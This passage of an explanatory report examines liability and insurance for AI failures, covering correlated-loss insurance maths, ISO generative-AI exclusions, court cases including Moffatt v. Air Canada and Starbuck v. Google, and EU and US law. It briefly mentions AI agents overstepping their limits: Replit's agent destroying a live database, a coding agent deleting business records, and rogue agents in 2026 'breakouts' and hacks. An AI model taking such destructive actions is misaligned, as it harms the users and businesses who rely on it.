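Even some developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He thinks a bill of that size would be very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could quite plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups. His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic had about $2 billion in annualised revenue, so they are a poor guide to the largest start-ups now. Trout also came to doubt that inability to pay is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not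 behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for customers matters more to them.

On balance, strict liability is most attractive when a firm that can pay harms strangers, especially if outsiders cannot tell how careful the firm was. It is less attractive when a shop's assistant gives a wrong refund that the customer notices and the shop can easily correct. Employer-like liability may be a reasonable compromise in that case, because customers would still have to show that the assistant did something wrong but would not have to investigate the model.

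### What an insurer needs

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. To set the premium, it needs to know how often losses occur (frequency) and how much they cost (severity). To be confident that the premiums will cover the claims, it also needs the losses to be mostly independent, so that one customer's loss does not make another's more likely.

AI makes all three difficult. The shop's tests could not rule out 300 failures a year, so at $1,000 per failure the expected annual loss could be as high as $300,000. If further tests lowered the upper bound to ten failures a year, a cautious insurer could base its premium on $10,000 instead. Reliability tests can pay for themselves through cheaper insurance. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to link test results to insurance directly by translating an agent's observed behaviour, its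 setting and its customers' exposure into the loss figures needed for a contract.

Whether losses are independent is a more basic problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) of about $3.1 million. With $20 million available, the insurer would run short in fewer than one year in 500.

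Now suppose all 1,000 shops use the same model, so a faulty update could make it fail everywhere at once. Each shop still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the average is still $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer would pay nothing, and in the other it would owe $1 billion. With $20 million available, it could pay two cents on the dollar. More customers would not help, because the new shops would fail at the same time as the others.

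Most real cases fall between these extremes. For n customers whose losses each have standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ with one another, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

Here n is 1,000 and σ is about $99,500. A correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from $3.1 million to about $22 million. Shops that use the same model may have different instructions, tools and customers, so they would not always all fail together. But even a weak correlation among many insured shops can make the insurer's reserves inadequate.

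Insurers can limit how many customers they accept from any one developer, or cap what they pay. Trout describes a policy with a $5 million limit per claim. If one data breach affects 100,000 people and leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total, because all the lawsuits come from the same error. The policyholder or the victims bear any losses above that limit.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk. The biggest problems were the maximum possible loss, the average loss and unequal information. A shop knows more than its insurer about how it uses AI, and shops with the riskiest assistants have the most reason to buy cover. In the association's survey, businesses that had experienced severe AI failures showed more interest in insurance.

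Insurance can also make a shop less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer can see whether the shop has bought the $50,000 precaution, it can reduce the premium by the $100,000 saved in expected claims, and the shop will buy the precaution. If the insurer cannot see this and pays every claim in full, the shop will not bother. To preserve the incentive, the insurer would have to leave more than half of each loss uninsured. Audits matter because they let the insurer check for the precaution and so cover more of the loss.

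Even a perfect policy would not make the shop's service profitable under strict liability. With the precaution in place, the insurer would have to charge at least $200,000 to cover the expected claims, plus its own costs, but the shop earns only $150,000. Insurance is more useful against a rare loss that could ruin the shop than against small failures that happen every week.

### Exclusions, AI policies and audits

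Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers often paid for AI-related losses under ordinary policies because the policies did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to the "silent cyber" cover of 20 years ago, when insurers paid for hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and then selling separate cyber policies, and Lyons sees the same pattern emerging for AI.

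In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives their scope:

| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
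| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The second category includes some harms to reputation and privacy, so the first two forms could matter for the gift leak. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, uses broad wording that excludes any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. The shop could argue that the leak arose from an ordinary order tool that supplied the wrong data, and the insurer could reply that the assistant wrote the message. Lyons expects many disputes of this kind. Some insurers go further. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI, and it advises customers to negotiate.

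*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions already in force, with no replacement coverage available from insurers in the states' regular licensed market. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reports that many policies still don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI, but many of them should probably check their policies.

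Some insurers sell dedicated cover. The Geneva Association describes several products, which would suit the shop to different degrees:

| Product | What it covers | Possible problem for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Losses from AI errors, in some versions without a lawsuit | The price depends on a measured error rate |
| Armilla's AI liability policy | Legal costs and damages from poor model performance, including hallucinations | The shop must show that a leak counts as poor performance |
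| AXA XL's addition to cyber policies | Tampering with training data, missing usage rights, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | It is mainly for firms that build their own models |
| A pilot policy from PICC, a Chinese insurer | Copyright, portrait and reputation claims over generated content | It does not cover wrong refunds |

Munich Re's approach is closest to the methods described earlier, because its experts examine the system and use its error rate to set the price. If the test measures that rate poorly, the price will not accurately reflect the risk.

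Audit standards are less developed. Insurers can require model audits, outside certification, incident reports or limits on use. But Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association's report that AI itself has no established certification system. Standards for how companies manage AI, such as ISO 42001 (from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the insurance forms), are still evolving. An insurer would learn from a certificate for good management that the shop has a process for checking model updates, but not how often its assistant leaks addresses. Asaka also warns that fast-changing models can make existing safeguards outdated, so an insurer would need to repeat its audits.

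Insurers could in principle make AI safer by charging careless companies more and refusing to cover the worst ones. Trout finds they have little scope to do this for frequent, small failures like the shop's, where liability and competition already give firms reasons to take care. He sees much more scope with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. For those he recommends compulsory cover from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the AI developers. The developers would then have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. But the mutual would insure only a handful of companies with similar technology, so a flaw they all shared could exhaust its funds. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

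## How courts and legislatures have assigned liability

Courts have mostly decided AI cases under laws that predate chatbots, such as those on careless statements, defamation and defective products. Few of these cases have reached a final judgment. Others settled or are still in progress, so they are weaker guides to what the hypothetical shop could expect.

### Two final decisions

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a refund dispute decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the case closest to the refund assistant. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow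 applications after travel, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue statement, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. (It made two $10 errors in its arithmetic, both at Moffatt's expense, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

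The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, because it did not explain how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without providing a copy. A company that could describe its testing might do better. But if the refund assistant promised a refund that the shop's policy did not allow, the tribunal's reasoning would apply almost unchanged.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group, and according to the ABA Journal, the answer falsely accused Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the journalist knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this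 up.

*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the judge's three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. The facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI because the journalist, the only known reader, did not believe the accusation. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot would have a much stronger case. The decision comes from a trial court, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

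### Two rulings that could still change

Germany's best-known ruling on AI liability concerns the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

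The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the companies to an online form. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, then ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment is dated 28 May, although *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) places it in June.

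Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list. A search engine had to act only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible for an AI overview because they considered it Google's own statement. The overview arranged the material in its own words and included claims that none of the linked pages made. The judges added that Google could have compared the overview with those pages but had not done so, even after the complaints.

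The Munich judgment was an interim injunction, and the companies had not asked for damages. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, compares the two rulings. The Berlin judges thought that users understand such summaries as information from other websites, for which Google supplies only the technical framework. The two courts applied different laws, so both results could stand, but the courts disagree about whose words an AI summary contains.

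In the United States, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's request on 24 July 2026 to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI produced between August and October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not contend that they were true.

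At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Adams therefore did not find that Google had defamed anyone. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion. Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He had brought a similar case against Meta and dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In Canada, as Schneier notes, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

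### A product-liability suit that ended in a settlement

Defamation law protects reputations, so American plaintiffs have turned to product liability for physical harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the app's characters. She argued that the app's design was defective, partly because it did not check users' ages properly. The company replied that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech.

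In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled. No jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

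The difference between design and content would matter to the shop. An order tool that gives a buyer's address to anyone with a gift receipt has a design fault. A false sentence about the refund policy looks more like content, so a customer would do better to sue for misrepresentation, as Moffatt did.

More product claims are pending. Stan counts over 20 lawsuits against OpenAI, including one that Florida filed on 1 June 2026, the first by a US state. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. No court has yet tested these allegations. Stan also writes that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, the US law that shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Google did not rely on that law when it asked Adams to dismiss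 Starbuck's case.

### Warnings to users

OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters. Cason's order, as Goldman quotes it, describes a user who had received repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT can give "flat-out fictional responses". Such a user would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

A similar argument failed for Air Canada. Its chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Google told the Munich court that people know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that the overview made sense on its own, with nothing to suggest it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In Delaware, Google argued that its disclaimers defeated Starbuck's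 claim, but Adams could not tell what the disclaimers had said or who had seen them, and left the question for later.

These decisions can be reconciled, because a warning protects a company to the extent that it changes what a reasonable reader believes. A journalist experimenting with ChatGPT has more reason to doubt the answer than a customer asking an airline about its own fares. The company also can't assume that a reader saw the warning, and the person whose reputation suffers never agreed to it. In the gift leak, a notice that "answers may contain mistakes" would be useless, because the address that caused the harm was correct.

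### Unpredictable output

An AI system's unpredictability helps a defendant more when the claimant has to prove fault. Walters argued that OpenAI had shown actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The argument failed because, in Adams's summary of the Georgia decision, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. The result resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, in that OpenAI knew some answers would be false but nobody there knew that this one would be.

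The Munich court did not need to find fault, because German law lets people stop a continuing interference with their rights whether or not anyone was careless. Google pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared, but the variability of its output counted against it. The judges replied that the algorithms might produce the text again, and Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, that they would not.

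Retraining a model could not guarantee compliance with such an order. Google could still comply by blocking overviews for searches that include the publisher's name, much as Replit protected live databases by changing the software around its agent. The order is practical because it concerns two named companies, while an order never to defame anyone would be much harder to obey.

Complaints also make later failures more predictable. Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received two letters from him in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams held that these warnings could support a finding of actual malice. She had not seen the letters, so Starbuck still has to show what they said and who read them.

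### Systems that act by themselves

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal described this as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to the airline. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

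The Munich judges likewise attributed the overview to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. They gave the overview's opinions less protection as free speech because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's convictions. Google was therefore responsible for the words as if they were its own, but had less protection for them than it would usually have for its own opinions. The judges explained that the overview was mainly a business activity. This is a reasonable basis for liability, though a higher court might want to examine the free-speech point more closely.

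An AI system's autonomy could still help an American defendant. To show actual malice, Starbuck has to prove the state of mind of the people at Google responsible for the statements. No employee wrote or approved the words, so he cannot question a writer and an editor as he could over a newspaper article, and he may have to rely on what employees knew about earlier failures.

Lawmakers could also make an AI-run business a legal entity. Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials announced a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Victims could then sue the firm, but it might have no money, and its creators might escape liability.

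### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has changed its product liability rules in ways that help people injured by software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

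Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its interaction with other products and any ability to learn after sale. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias's lift company therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what the lift would learn.

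The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them, but she gets two kinds of help. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations, the court must also presume part of her case unless the manufacturer disproves it:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
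|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, or its causing the harm, is likely | Whichever of these she has shown to be likely |

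The last presumption is particularly useful for claims about AI models, whose failures even developers often cannot explain.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its own model and keeps updating it will usually have that control. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, is liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. Manufacturers can still argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but that will be hard to argue about hallucinations or leaks, which developers have known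 about for years.

The directive has large gaps, however. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. A coding agent's developer could therefore be liable for deleting someone's family photographs but not PocketOS's business records. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not covered by themselves, so the directive would not help a customer with a wrong refund or the buyer in the gift leak. In the EU, the buyer would have to claim compensation under data protection law.

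Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there would have to rely on older national law, because a directive generally does not let an individual sue a private company directly. Judges must interpret that older law in line with the directive as far as they can. A developer that sells across Europe therefore has to check each country's rules and when they take effect.

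### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

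The breakouts of 2026 revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who worry that the law does not fully protect the public or European businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The new Product Liability Directive would do little for a company like Hugging Face, because it lets only individuals claim compensation and exempts products that a manufacturer has not yet released.

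The AI Act regulates companies but does not compensate their victims. The Munich judges pointed out that it gives an injured party only the right to complain to the authorities, in addition to any rights under other laws. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has nonetheless repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would not close the gap. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, which may not include a general-purpose model in testing, and victims would still have had to prove fault. A new proposal would need to cover harm to businesses and harm caused by models that companies have not yet released.

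### Proposals in the US Congress

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when these systems cause harm through misuse. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for what their models unintentionally do to third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This resembles strict liability for harm to strangers. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

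As of early December, the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Transformer describes two other major proposals for regulating frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. Neither is law, and none of the three would override stronger state rules.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product-liability suits against developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless someone reintroduces them.

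### Test results and incident records as evidence

No benchmark score decided any of the cases above, either as proof of a defect or of reasonable care. Some of the companies were hurt by having no evidence that they had checked their systems' output. Google did not show the Munich court that it or its AI had checked the claims about the publisher. Air Canada could not show what care it had taken with its chatbot. It also offered no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. OpenAI, by contrast, presented an expert witness whose testimony Walters did not rebut.

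These cases are too few to show how courts generally treat test results, but the legal rules suggest how lawyers could use those results. In a negligence case, the shop could present its 10,000 conversations without a leak as evidence of care. The buyer's lawyer would reply that none involved a gift receipt, and would ask for the managing director's signed list of what the tests left out. That list might show that the shop knew of the gap.

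The same clean test would be less useful against a claim that the assistant was defective, because a low average failure rate does not excuse revealing a particular person's address. The investigation afterwards could matter more, because if the shop's reruns showed that the leaks stopped once it changed the order tool, a judge could reasonably conclude that the tool's design had caused them.

General error rates are weaker evidence about a single case. Schneier cites tests in which AI Overviews were wrong about 10% of the time, and multiplies this by more than five trillion searches a year to get 16,000 false summaries every second. That calculation assumes every search produces an overview, so the true number must be lower. A claimant could use the 10% rate to help show that Google should have expected errors, but not to show that any precaution would have prevented the error about her.

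Starbuck's letters and posts recording his earlier complaints helped his claim survive. He also relies on the chatbot's output about itself, including that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people like him. Google objected that he could not call the system unreliable and then trust this output. Adams accepted both statements for now because they could possibly be true.

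The model's own figures for how many users saw the accusations should carry little weight at trial without other support, because a language model can produce an exact number without access to any record of its users. The same is true of the apology from Replit's agent, which should also carry little weight on its own. Google's server logs would be much better evidence of who saw the accusations, and Starbuck can now ask for them.
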